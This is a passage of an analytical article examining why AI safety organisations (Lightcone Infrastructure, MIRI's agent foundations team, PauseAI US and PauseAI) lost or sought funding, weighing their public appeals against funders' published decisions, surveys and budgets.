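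Lightcone converted the Rose Garden Inn, a hotel in downtown Berkeley, into Lighthaven, a conference campus of about 30,000 square feet. It paid $16.5 million for the hotel and spent at least $6 million renovating it. Jaan Tallinn lent Lightcone the purchase money, according to *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, a forum thread about the closing of Lightcone's earlier offices. The mortgage costs $1 million a year in interest. Tallinn, Lightcone's main creditor, also supplies most of the money for SFF, its main remaining funder.

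Lightcone Infrastructure's other work is harder to label. In June 2023 it listed its activities as including running events, investigating harm caused by people and institutions in the community, and supporting a training programme for AI safety researchers. It ran the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace, in 2022 and early 2023, and wrote the software for SFF's grant process. Six or seven core staff do all this, moving between projects as needed.

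### What the appeals asked for

The earliest of the three appeals dates from 14 June 2023, according to LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure*, an index of posts about the organisation. That was exactly a year before Berger announced Good Ventures' exits. In the post, Lightcone asked for $3 million to $6 million and said that funding had been tight since FTX collapsed, but did not mention any trouble with Open Philanthropy.

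In late 2024, with about $200,000 in the bank, Lightcone asked for $3 million to cover the next 12 months. Habryka budgeted $4.45 million in yearly costs and $2.55 million in income from Lighthaven, which left a $1.9 million shortfall. Lightcone also owed a $1 million interest payment that it had postponed from November to March. So about a third of the target was for the postponed interest, and the rest was for Lightcone's usual operating shortfall.

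Habryka wrote that all of Lightcone's past funders considered it cost-effective, but that they could no longer pay, or expected to pay less, for reasons "mostly orthogonal to cost-effectiveness". He argued that ordinary donors should give because the people who normally look for the best grants had approved of Lightcone but could not act on their opinion.

By December 2025 Lightcone Infrastructure had less than a month's money left. It needed about $2 million to continue as before and hoped for $3 million. If it raised less than $1.4 million, Habryka expected to shut the organisation down, sell Lighthaven and find somewhere safe for LessWrong's content. If it raised just over $1.4 million, Lightcone would mortgage a neighbouring property it owned outright, which would cost about $70,000 a year in interest and some lost bookings. He again attributed the shortage to "political or institutional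 constraints" on funders, and said that staff at Coefficient Giving, SFF and FLI all rated Lightcone highly.

### How three funders became one sixth

The late-2024 appeal includes a short calculation of how much of Lightcone's old funding was left:

1. In 2022 Lightcone had three main funders: the FTX Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and SFF. Each counts as one third.
2. The FTX Future Fund closed in November 2022, which leaves two thirds.
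3. Good Ventures stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone, which leaves one third.
4. Tallinn is withholding half of whatever SFF recommends until the withheld money reaches $1.29 million. Half of one third is one sixth.

The FTX Future Fund had given Lightcone money and encouraged it to expand quickly. After FTX collapsed, its estate, which recovers money for the exchange's creditors, sued Lightcone. Habryka spent most of his energy in 2023 on the case. Lightcone settled for $1.7 million, around half of what it had received from the fund, and spent another 15% on lawyers. Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation put up the $1.7 million as an advance on future donations. Tallinn decided it would be fairer to recover only $1.29 million, effectively giving Lightcone the other $410,000.

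Lightcone had already received the withheld sixth and used it to pay the settlement, so it is not money that a funder refused to give.

Habryka said that his sums were extremely rough. The main problem is that he treated the three funders as equal, which they probably weren't. Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants came to $2.25 million a year, while the settlement figures imply that FTX gave about $3.4 million in total, before Lightcone paid half of it back. With those two funders gone, the remaining funding is half of SFF's original share. That would be a quarter of Lightcone's 2022 funding if SFF had supplied half of it, and a tenth if SFF had supplied a fifth.

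Habryka's choice of 2022 as the starting point also makes the fall look steeper, because FTX's money came only that year and Lightcone spent far more than it had before. In 2023 Lightcone cut its spending from about $8 million a year to about $3 million. A sixth of $8 million is about $1.3 million, more than two fifths of the smaller budget, so even by Habryka's own estimate SFF could still cover a good part of what Lightcone needed.

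The withholding was also temporary and was probably near its end by December 2025. SFF had offered to add 12.5 cents to each dollar Lightcone raised, up to $325,000 in total. Lightcone had applied for 25 cents, but Tallinn was withholding half. Habryka wrote that if donors gave enough to claim the whole match, Lightcone would be very close to receiving its SFF money in full again. If so, Tallinn must already have withheld a little under $1 million, and SFF must have recommended nearly $2 million for Lightcone since the settlement.

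### Friends on the panel

Habryka gave another reason why Lightcone could not rely on SFF. About half of SFF's recommenders have historically had to recuse themselves from judging Lightcone, because many are friends with its staff and SFF is strict about such ties. A recused recommender draws no funding curve for Lightcone, so Lightcone's SFF money has to come from the other half of the panel. Lightcone would receive more if SFF chose only recommenders who were free to judge it.

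This is plausible, since Lightcone helped design SFF's process and knows most of the people whom SFF might recruit. But recusals probably held down SFF's grants in 2022 as well, so they do little to explain why Lightcone's income fell afterwards. They also make SFF's support more convincing, because the recommenders who recuse themselves are probably the ones who most favour Lightcone, and it has kept getting grants on the votes of the others.

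Because of a similar conflict, Lightcone never applied to two more funders, the LTFF and its sister fund for community projects, the EA Infrastructure Fund. Habryka spent 10–20% of his time for five years as a manager of the LTFF. He was confident that both funds would judge Lightcone favourably, but in late 2024 he listed them among the funders "unable to give" to it. One reader pointed out that the Infrastructure Fund seemed able to support other projects of its own parent charity, which looked like a closer tie. Habryka replied that the two funds shared a key manager. If that manager turned Lightcone down at one fund, Habryka might be tempted to retaliate at the other, and nobody could easily rule that out.

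The Infrastructure Fund made a grant to Lightcone in mid-2025, while Habryka was still working for the LTFF. So at least one of the funders he had described as unavailable in late 2024 gave money within a year, and his own caution was part of the reason it had been unavailable. He doubts that the fund will make another grant, because he expects its new leaders to worry more about being associated with Lightcone.

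### Two exits at Open Philanthropy

In September 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $4.5 million over two years for Lightcone's general support, citing the offices and LessWrong as examples of Lightcone's work. In 2023 it recommended another $2.96 million over two years, with $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 as an "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's work. Average annual support fell by about a third, from $2.25 million to $1.48 million.

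Open Philanthropy had therefore begun to withdraw before Good Ventures announced its exits in June 2024. In his appeals, Habryka describes the 2024 change but not Open Philanthropy's earlier decision to stop funding Lightcone's community work, which it made while still willing to spend $2.59 million on the organisation.

Moskovitz's comments make the reasons for the 2024 decision fairly clear, but the 2023 one is harder to explain. Open Philanthropy gave no reasons when it published the grant. Muehlhauser, who worked there, warned in November 2024 against guessing in such cases. He wrote that Open Philanthropy turned down most of what it saw, for many different reasons, and that people could not tell from a refusal alone which one applied.

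Open Philanthropy's division of the money suggests that it was judging particular activities. If it had mainly worried about being seen with Lightcone, it would hardly have promised most of a $3 million grant to the same organisation under the same leader. Some of the other work had already ended when the offices closed. Much of what remained was the conversion of the hotel, an expensive bet on property that Lightcone had made when donors were far more generous. Open Philanthropy had already paid part of the renovation costs, and its staff may have decided not to pay more.

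Reputation may have mattered too. According to TimothyTelleenLawton (2025), in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, which introduces a podcast interview, Habryka thinks Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around "mid 2023 or early 2024". The change could have influenced the exit grant if it happened in mid 2023, but early 2024 would have been too late. A refusal on merit looks somewhat more likely for 2023, but the evidence is thin, and nobody at Open Philanthropy seems to have explained the refusal in public.

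Lightcone's association with the rationality community does put some people off, including people who choose to work with it. In October 2025 it built the website for *Deciding to Win*, a report on how to reform the Democratic Party. When Habryka described the project in his December appeal, he added a disclaimer at the request of the report's team. The team said they had hired Lightcone only because it could build an excellent site quickly, and that they did not endorse its other activities or philosophical views. A donor with political interests could plausibly want even more distance from Lightcone than this paying customer did.

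### What the grantmaker confirmed

Eli Rose was a grantmaker on the Open Philanthropy team that tries to bring more people into work on global catastrophic risks, and had handled several of the grants to Lightcone. Rose commented under the late-2024 appeal, and Lightcone reprinted the whole comment a year later.

Rose confirmed Habryka's account that Good Ventures' decision to leave the area had ended Open Philanthropy's consideration of Lightcone, and that Rose thought well of Lightcone's websites. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been "strongly positive" for the team's goals, and would probably remain so for at least some years. Rose added that readers who shared Lightcone's outlook could reasonably consider it one of their best options for a donation. Staff of a funder that has stopped paying rarely give an appeal such support. Rose had nothing obvious to gain from writing this, and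 mentioned having felt less in tune with LessWrong than some other commenters.

But the Open Philanthropy team had not yet decided whether to renew Lightcone's grant, or for how much, and Rose wrote "I'm not sure where we would have landed there." Users write most of what appears on LessWrong, so extra money may not improve it much. Rose guessed that the value of each further dollar fell three to ten times more steeply than at many other grantees, and called the number "very made-up". Rose was also sceptical of some of Lightcone's planned projects and had no strong view on its current work outside LessWrong, which includes Lighthaven.

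Habryka's summary is more favourable than this. In December 2025 he wrote that the staff responsible for evaluating Lightcone thought it was probably still "highly cost-effective" but could not recommend grants because of their funders' constraints. He may also have been relying on private conversations. Rose's public comment supports his explanation of why the process stopped, but not his confidence about what the staff would have decided if it had continued. They might have renewed the grant at a lower level, or only for LessWrong.

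### What Open Philanthropy's surveys found

Habryka also quoted internal Open Philanthropy research that is hard to find elsewhere. In 2020, Open Philanthropy asked people who seemed to be doing promising work in areas such as AI safety which organisations, people and programmes had helped them get there. About 200 replied. Staff gave more weight to respondents whose future work they expected to matter more, added up the credit each organisation received, and compared it with the organisation's spending. The result was a cost per "impact point", so lower is better.

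| Organisation | What it does | Cost per impact point |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | summer programme for talented school students | $9 |
| LessWrong | forum | $46 |
| 80,000 Hours | career advice | $88 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism, with the EA Forum | events, groups and a forum | $223 |
| Center for Applied Rationality | workshops on reasoning | $273 |

On this measure LessWrong did almost twice as well as 80,000 Hours, and only SPARC beat it. SPARC relies mostly on volunteers, whose time the calculation treats as free. Open Philanthropy chose these organisations partly because it could easily get their budgets, and Lightcone removed one that had scored worse than LessWrong, at that organisation's request.

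The figures come from the funder's own staff and predate the dispute, which makes them better evidence than anything Lightcone could have calculated for itself, but they have serious limits. Rose noted that people who agree to fill in such a survey have mostly had good experiences, so it probably misses harm. The survey also measured LessWrong's average value up to 2020, not what an extra dollar would do in 2026. It does not cover Lighthaven, which did not yet exist.

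Open Philanthropy surveyed about 350 people in 2023, and the results covered more of Lightcone's work this time. Respondents chose their four most important influences from a long list. They named 80,000 Hours about 125 times, university groups 90 times, LessWrong 40 times and Lightcone's other work 15 times. These numbers exclude the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, which respondents named 45 times. Habryka divided the mentions by rough budgets and got 6.8 mentions per million dollars for Lightcone and 6.4 for 80,000 Hours. He called this "an abuse of numbers", and the two figures are too close to show which organization did better.

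The gap between 40 and 15 is more interesting because it roughly matches the division Open Philanthropy made in 2023 between the work it kept funding and the work it stopped funding. It is unclear whether its staff had these results when they decided, but the survey at least shows that they could have had ordinary reasons for considering LessWrong the stronger part of Lightcone.

### Objections to donating

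The best-known critic is Mikhail Samin, who published a case against donating to Lightcone. Habryka included a summary of it among the endorsements in his December 2025 appeal. Samin wrote that Lightcone used its resources in ways the community would not endorse, and that he knew donors who regretted their gifts. He accused Habryka of putting personal conflicts ahead of shared goals. He also objected that Lightcone was willing to help people whose work he considers a threat to everyone's survival.

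Samin's claim that LessWrong costs much less to run than Lightcone spends is easier for an outsider to check than his complaints about Habryka's character. Habryka put the cost of servers at about $120,000 a year, and the labour of the roughly four people who work on the site at about $800,000. In 2025 Lightcone's work apart from Lighthaven used about $1.7 million in donations. Samin is right that Lightcone costs a good deal more than LessWrong, though LessWrong probably accounts for more than half of that $1.7 million. The two also disagree about how much the site needs. Habryka thinks that with only basic maintenance it would slowly die within three or four years, as the original LessWrong did when it failed to adapt to mobile phones.

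None of this contradicts what Lightcone reported about its funders, but it offers other reasons why a funder might refuse. If Samin is right about how Lightcone behaves, or if the site could run on much less money, Good Ventures may have turned down a weaker grant than the appeals suggest, whatever its motives.

Some readers questioned the pay. One, writing under a pseudonym, noted that Lightcone budgeted $1.4 million for six people, or about $230,000 each, and asked whether it had considered halving salaries. Habryka answered that it had already done so for the past six to eight months. He had given up his own salary and donated about $300,000 to Lightcone at the end of 2023. The $230,000 also included payroll taxes, insurance, office space and food, and actual salaries were about 20% lower. Lightcone's normal policy is to pay around 70% of what staff could earn in industry. These answers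 deal with most of the objection, though Habryka warned that the lower pay was not sustainable.

The doubts about Lighthaven are better supported. Lightcone originally expected the campus to lose money every year, and in late 2024 it predicted that the losses would end in 2025.

| Lighthaven | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 costs, including interest | $1.8 million | $2.6 million |
| 2024 revenue | $1.0 million | $1.8 million |
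| 2024 loss | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| 2025 costs, including interest | $2.6 million | $3.6 million |
| 2025 revenue | $2.6 million | $3.2 million |
| 2025 loss | none | $0.4 million |

In both years customers paid far more than Lightcone had expected, but its costs rose by at least as much. About $300,000 of the 2025 costs was property tax, which Lightcone may get back if it wins an exemption. It also had to make a late interest payment of $1 million in 2025, so Lighthaven used about $1.4 million of the $3.1 million that Lightcone spent from donations that year. People who donate because of LessWrong are therefore also helping to pay for the conference campus.

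Several commenters asked Lightcone to let donors choose between supporting LessWrong and supporting Lighthaven, its conference campus. One donor cared mainly about LessWrong and worried that the campus's debts would bring the site down. Another person would have recommended Lighthaven to anyone but doubted that LessWrong was better than the independent blogs they thought it had drained of readers. Habryka replied that separating the donations would not mean much, because the same staff did both kinds of work and Lightcone could not default on the mortgage without coming close to bankruptcy.

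Lightcone's estimates of its own influence also need some discounting. In 2025 it designed the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how advanced AI might develop, written mainly by the AI Futures Project. Habryka gave Lightcone about 30% of the credit, but disclosed in a footnote that the AI Futures team's own estimates were closer to 15%. Both figures are judgements, but the gap shows how generously an organisation can rate its own work, even when it is open about the disagreement.

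### What the drives raised

Lightcone depended heavily on individual donors even before the long appeals. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave $1 million each, and the blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000. The drive that began in late 2024 opened with a $150,000 gift, and Lightcone then named part of the campus gardens after the donor. The drive raised just over $2 million, about a third short of its target.

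Lightcone still got through 2025 without the emergency loan it had planned. Mid-year grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund paid the postponed interest. The donations it received that year roughly matched the $3.1 million of spending they funded, so about $1 million probably came from outside the drive, much of it from those two funders. The appeal had warned donors that institutions could hardly help any more, but these two filled most of the gap that the public had left.

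The December 2025 drive did less well, at least on Lightcone's main donation page. By August 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* had raised $1,458,355 of its $2 million goal from 69 supporters, only $1,200 more than in June. SFF's match would add about $182,000, for a total of roughly $1.64 million. That is enough to avoid closure by Lightcone's own estimate, but not enough to continue as before. The true total may be higher, because Lightcone invited some donors, such as those giving large amounts of cryptocurrency, to arrange transfers directly.

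At least one large donor, who had given $100,000 the year before, did not give again. They explained that LessWrong was great and deserved money, but that they felt lukewarm about Lightcone's publicity campaigns, its work for Democrats and most conferences. They would rather have seen its staff doing research and building new things. This donor had no political or institutional constraint and declined on the merits of Lightcone's current work.

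Lightcone does not seem to have published a new annual appeal by early December 2026, though the previous one did not come out until 13 December. Moskovitz's money for Lightcone Commons is weak evidence that he would now fund LessWrong or Lighthaven, since it is not a grant to either.

Lightcone could also look to the staff of AI companies, many of whom read LessWrong and will soon have a lot to give away. But in the discussion of the December appeal, Habryka said he would not want people working at the leading AI companies to supply more than about 40% of Lightcone's funding, with an exception for safety staff at Google DeepMind. He expected donors who know one another to put pressure on Lightcone if it disagreed with them. He also wrote that he intensely regretted having relied so much on Open Philanthropy.

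## Agent foundations research: MIRI and smaller groups

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, was for years the best-known home of agent foundations research. Todd's list put most of this research below Open Philanthropy's bar, so the field is a likely place to find funding refused on merit. MIRI is the best case to examine because Open Philanthropy published long explanations of its grants to MIRI, and MIRI publicly explained why it gave up the research.

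### What agent foundations researchers study

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Agent foundations researchers try to define mathematically what an agent, a goal and a decision are. They hope a proper understanding of these concepts will help people build advanced AI that keeps the goals its makers intended. They mostly use logic and probability theory, and do few experiments on existing AI models.

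One of their research problems is called "tiling agents". Abram Demski, who worked on it at MIRI, describes it as the question of when an agent that can modify itself will preserve certain properties, such as safety. He also describes it more broadly as the question of when one intelligence can trust another.

The problem is easiest to see with an AI that acts only after proving, in some formal system of logic T, that the action is safe. Suppose it considers building a successor that follows the same rule. The successor may be smarter, so the AI cannot predict each of its actions. Instead, the AI has to argue in general that whatever the successor does will be safe because T will have proved it safe. But the AI itself reasons inside T, so it would have to prove within T that T is reliable.

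Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, limits an AI's ability to trust a successor that reasons in the same formal system, T. The theorem says that for any statement P, if T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can already prove P. If T could prove this conditional for every statement, it could therefore prove every statement, including the false ones. The AI could give its successor a weaker system, which T may be able to prove reliable, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. Researchers are looking for conditions under which an agent can reasonably trust a successor without this loss.

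Another problem is logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. In 2016, MIRI's researchers produced a result on this called logical induction, which later affected how much money MIRI received.

### Why MIRI closed its team

MIRI has changed its plans several times, as its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, recounted in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Malo, 2024). Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would lead to greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to making such AI safe. Agent foundations became its main focus in 2013. In 2017 it moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy research, and in December 2020 Nate Soares, now its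 president, wrote that this research had "largely failed".

MIRI spent the next two years looking for better ideas. In 2023 it decided to concentrate on persuading governments and the public that AI developers must stop. Bourgon wrote that his colleagues had lost hope of anyone finding a technical solution in time, and that the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than they expected. One person at MIRI disagreed in a footnote to Bourgon's post, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that it should use its agent foundations experience to develop theory that regulators could use.

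The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained in its newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become "increasingly pessimistic" about getting significant results soon enough. Senior staff considered changing the team's focus or letting it become an independent group that would raise its own money and use MIRI's charitable status, an arrangement MIRI already had with AI Impacts. They decided against both.

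MIRI could have afforded to keep its agent foundations team. MIRI (2024) expected to have $16 million in reserve at the end of 2024, enough for just over two years, and it cancelled a planned fundraiser because it didn't need one. It had spent less than expected that year, and its investments had done well. It had been scaling back its alignment research since late 2020, while it was still receiving large grants.

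The team left MIRI in the same month that Good Ventures announced it would stop funding several areas, but the two events are probably unrelated. Demski wrote that the process leading to the team's closure took up much of his research time in the first half of 2024, so MIRI was considering the closure well before the announcement.

The researchers do not seem to have left by choice either. MIRI wrote of "parting ways", but Demski wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he was out of a job. A MIRI staff member who replied to comments on the newsletter also said that the leaders made the decision, because they did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The staff member still thought the research did more good than harm. The evidence clearly points to a change of plan at MIRI.

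Some readers of the newsletter thought the plan was inconsistent. One argued that a pause in AI development is useful only if people do something with the extra time, so MIRI should at least have lent the researchers its charitable status. Another had drafted an open letter against the closure, but decided after talking to the team that they would be better off outside MIRI, where they could raise and control their own money and would no longer belong to an organisation that "was not hopeful about their work". A third suggested that funders who disliked MIRI's politics might be more willing to support the research once it was separate.

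### Open Philanthropy's published doubts

Open Philanthropy doubted agent foundations research before MIRI's leaders did. In 2016 it considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, and wrote that it had decided against the larger sum "primarily because of our strong reservations" about the research.

Open Philanthropy said that, to reach this view, it asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed the first four, with two advisers on each. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, a staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research programme, and the decision-makers and advisers then discussed it for a day.

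Most reviewers thought the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The clearest exception was a paper on getting proof-checking software to reason about itself, which its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years.

Most of the advisers also did not think that solving these problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Eight years later, Soares and Yudkowsky gave a similar reason for ending their support. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median guess was that AI with general human-level abilities was nine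 years away.

Open Philanthropy disclosed most of the review's weaknesses. It had asked MIRI to favour papers by newer staff, to learn what an additional researcher would contribute, so the sample may have missed some of the best work. MIRI had predicted that, without a much longer exchange, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. The fifth result, logical induction, received no outside review because MIRI had asked for confidentiality. Christiano, who had thought about these subjects for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most favourable. Open Philanthropy called its view of the research's potential "particularly tentative".

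In its announcement of the grant, MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative", so MIRI and the funder agreed on what the reviewers had thought.

Open Philanthropy's concerns went beyond the merit of MIRI's research. It complained that MIRI communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways" that had put mainstream AI researchers off the subject, and that some staff had behaved unprofessionally. It also chose the size of the grant partly to signal its attitude. But it listed the research first among its reservations and gave it as the main reason for refusing the larger grant.

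Over the next four years Open Philanthropy gave MIRI far more.

| Year | Grant | Period | Reason for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | one year | doubts about the research, balanced by MIRI's early work on the alignment problem and other benefits |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | three years | a very positive review of logical induction |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | two years | a committee's combined judgement |
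| 2020 | $7,703,750 | two years | a committee's combined judgement |

The 2017 increase depended heavily on one machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom others in the field considered outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found a comparable researcher as excited about MIRI's work. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance but now thought there was a "nontrivial chance" that the research would prove extremely valuable. It had also made several other AI safety grants since 2016, so it worried less that a big grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

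In 2019 and 2020 Open Philanthropy wrote that its view of the basic arguments for and against supporting MIRI had changed little. The 2020 grant was nevertheless the largest MIRI had ever received. MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and the money still due from the previous one came to $4.38 million a year, about 60% of its expected budget. Open Philanthropy had become MIRI's main supporter after publishing serious doubts about its research. However, all its grants from 2017 onwards were for general support, when MIRI was focused mainly on its newer engineering research, so they are weak evidence that Open Philanthropy had come to like agent foundations.

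The 2016 decision is an unusually well-documented refusal on merit. Open Philanthropy published the sum it turned down, its reasons, and the names of its four technical advisers, though it kept the eight outside reviewers anonymous. But it refused only part of the money, six years before the first of the 2022 to 2026 appeals, and MIRI's income then grew. A theory group could truthfully tell donors today that Open Philanthropy had doubted agent foundations research, but would mislead them if it left out the $14.1 million that followed.

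### MIRI's 2025 appeal

In late 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. It had spent about $7.1 million that year and expected to end it with $10 million in reserve, enough for about 15 months at its middle estimate of $8 million for the 2026 budget. Raising the full $6 million would bring the total to $16 million, enough for two years. Lightcone's appeal at about the same time was far more urgent.

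MIRI (2025) wrote that it did not know how many past funders would support its communications and governance work, or how many new ones would help. It had said nearly the same thing a year earlier, when it asked possible donors to get in touch so it could judge how easily it could grow. MIRI did not say that any funder had refused it.

MIRI's accounts suggest that it received little new money in between. If it started 2025 with the $16 million it had expected, spent $7.1 million and finished with $10 million, it received only about $1 million from donations and investment returns combined. Large funders may have been unwilling to support the new work, or MIRI may not have asked them. Its posts do not mention applying to Open Philanthropy after 2020.

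SFF did support the new work. In its 2025 round it recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, of which $1,392,000 was a pledge to match outside donations dollar for dollar until 31 December. The other $215,000 was a Speculation Grant. MIRI told donors that the first $1.6 million would be matched, so the Speculation Grant probably had the same condition, as some others did in that round.

Nearly all of this money, $1,561,000, came from SFF's Freedom Track, and the Main Track contributed $46,000. Bourgon and Soares were both Main Track recommenders that year, and SFF's strict conflict-of-interest rules presumably kept them from judging their own organisation. The other four Main Track recommenders apparently had little enthusiasm for MIRI, while at least one of the three on the Freedom Track must have had a great deal. As with Encode, a different panel might have produced a very different result.

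The comments under the appeal suggest another reason some donors hold back. One reader wanted a list of MIRI's recent outputs and what they had cost. A MIRI employee, speaking in a personal capacity, replied that the organisation wanted to stay free to try many unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, "without exhaustive justification of each one". The employee wrote that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give MIRI less. The reader answered that other groups with equally varied work still explained their results to funders.

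The employee called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk at the time" and said the research push of 2020 and 2021 was the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. MIRI had also kept much of its research unpublished by default for years, to avoid speeding up the development of dangerous AI. Outside evaluators could not judge that research, so a grantmaker applying ordinary standards of merit would have found MIRI harder to fund even if the work was good.

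### Researchers looking for their own money

About a month after the team closed, Demski published an appeal, *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Abram, 2024), in which he wrote that he had been applying for grants and jobs but had not yet secured funding. He had opened a Patreon account, through which supporters could pay him monthly, but did not ask for a particular sum or name any funder that had turned him down. One supporter soon chose the $500 tier, and a reader urged him to add one at $10,000 a month. Another reader pointed out that US donors could deduct their gifts from their taxes if he also applied through Manifund.

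Demski did not expect Patreon to become his main source of income, but he hoped it would. He would rather take money from people who already valued his work than "justify my work regularly in grant applications". He made the appeal because he had lost his job and disliked the usual way of getting grants, and it contains no evidence that a funder had judged his research inadequate. He also planned to work more openly than he had at MIRI. He thought secret research was slower because it lacked the feedback that public research gets. A more public record should also help funders assess him.

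A smaller appeal, *Steve Petersen seeking funding*, asked for $12,000 per semester so that Petersen, whose work connects academic philosophy with AI safety, could teach less and do more research. A friend wrote it, acknowledged possible bias, and praised Petersen's theory of abstraction, which bears on the research of other theorists such as John Wentworth and Sam Eisenstat. The friend did not claim that anyone had declined to fund Petersen.

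Large funders have little reason to consider small requests. In late 2024, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) wrote that Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants tended to be in the high hundreds of thousands or low millions of dollars, so it would not fund people who needed less. The manager argued that for much technical safety research, the LTFF was "the most obvious and sometimes only place people apply to".

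The manager went through the alternatives:

- A programme at Schmidt Futures, another philanthropic funder, excluded research on catastrophic risks.
- Grants from the UK government's AI safety institute and from OpenAI were often short-lived or had large minimum sizes.
- Manifund could not guarantee that anyone with money would look at a project, and it made every application public.

Some other funders were too worried about publicity to support controversial work, or accepted applications only at certain times. More than two thirds of participants in a typical round of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, applied to the LTFF for funding.

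The LTFF manager wrote this description of other funders to persuade people to donate to LTFF. Its claims are specific enough to check, and the point about grant sizes fits the $200,000 minimum that Open Philanthropy usually set for first grants in its AI governance call. But the manager deliberately left out SFF, admitting to knowing less about it. SFF is the large funder that matters most to agent foundations researchers, and in 2025 it recommended the following grants to theorists.

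| Recipient | Amount recommended | Charity that receives the money |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | MIRI and Ashgro, half each |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (two projects) | $244,000 | Ashgro |
| David Lorell | $230,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| James Payor | $202,000 | Good Forever Foundation |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | $140,000 | Ashgro |

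These grants total $1,667,000, about 5% of the round. The table slightly understates Payor's funding, because Payor could keep all of an earlier $210,000 Speculation Grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not publish its recommenders' reasons, but the money did not depend only on the two MIRI leaders on the panel. The Main Track, where they sat, supplied $634,000, and the Freedom Track supplied $691,000. The rest came from an average of all the recommenders' preferences.

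The LTFF manager's claim that researchers sometimes had nowhere else to apply therefore needs some qualification for agent foundations. Theorists could apply to SFF if they met its deadline and found a charity to receive the money. Wentworth and Lorell used Lightcone, which was itself short of money, and its closure would have forced them to find another charity. MIRI decided in 2024 not to sponsor its former team as an independent group, but a year later it agreed to receive half of the Eisenstat grant.

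Researchers who needed money quickly or lacked a sponsor had fewer options, and the LTFF's closure in 2026 removed one of the main ones. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, is too new to have a record of funding theory.

In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a total of $351,000 from Tallinn and Moskovitz for AI Impacts. MIRI will receive the money on behalf of AI Impacts, which uses MIRI's charitable status. This is a small sign that Moskovitz does not object to every project connected to MIRI, but the money will not fund MIRI's own campaign or agent foundations research.

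## Grassroots campaigning: PauseAI US and PauseAI

PauseAI US and PauseAI organise ordinary people to push for a halt to the building of ever more powerful AI, much the same goal as MIRI's campaign. Both have appealed to the public for money. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, has also accused Open Philanthropy of turning her down in order to help Anthropic.

### Two organisations with one name

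PauseAI, sometimes called PauseAI Global, grew out of a chat server that Joep Meindertsma set up in 2023. It became a Dutch foundation in February 2024 and now supports national groups in more than 15 countries. PauseAI US is a separate organisation, which Elmore runs from California. She had organised effective altruism groups at Harvard and studied wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities before she turned to AI. The two organisations have worked together only informally, and many people confuse them.

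PauseAI US and PauseAI both ask for an international treaty to pause the development of the most advanced AI. *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), by the British group's organiser, describes a plan in which an international agency would decide when developers could safely build more powerful systems. Governments could enforce the agency's decisions because so few companies make the necessary chips.

Both groups think their work would be useful even without a treaty. PauseAI US (2024) wrote that most of its effect would probably come from moving the "Overton window", the range of policies that people consider acceptable, so that milder safety laws become easier to pass. Its programme for the first half of 2025 consisted of a protest every quarter, monthly leafleting and social events, and workshops to teach volunteers to write to and call their legislators. Its organising director, Felix De Simone,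 had spoken to 16 congressional offices since August 2024. He wrote that many of them had not previously heard of the risk of losing control of AI.

PauseAI does similar work in more places. In February 2026 its British group helped organise a march of about 300 people past the London offices of OpenAI and other AI companies. PauseAI held a conference in the European Parliament the same month. It has also built a tool that lets supporters email their representatives in under a minute.

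In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an appeal from mid-2026, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, argue that expert briefings often fail because politicians gain nothing by acting on them. They cite Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with them at the Brussels conference but asked for more public support.

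### November 2024: nothing from SFF's main round

PauseAI US held a question-and-answer thread on the EA Forum in November 2024 because it had money only until the end of the year. It had received several Speculation Grants from SFF and then nothing in the main round, which surprised Elmore. She asked for $150,000 to fund the group until mid-2025. The group expected to spend about $295,000 a year, mostly on salaries for three staff.

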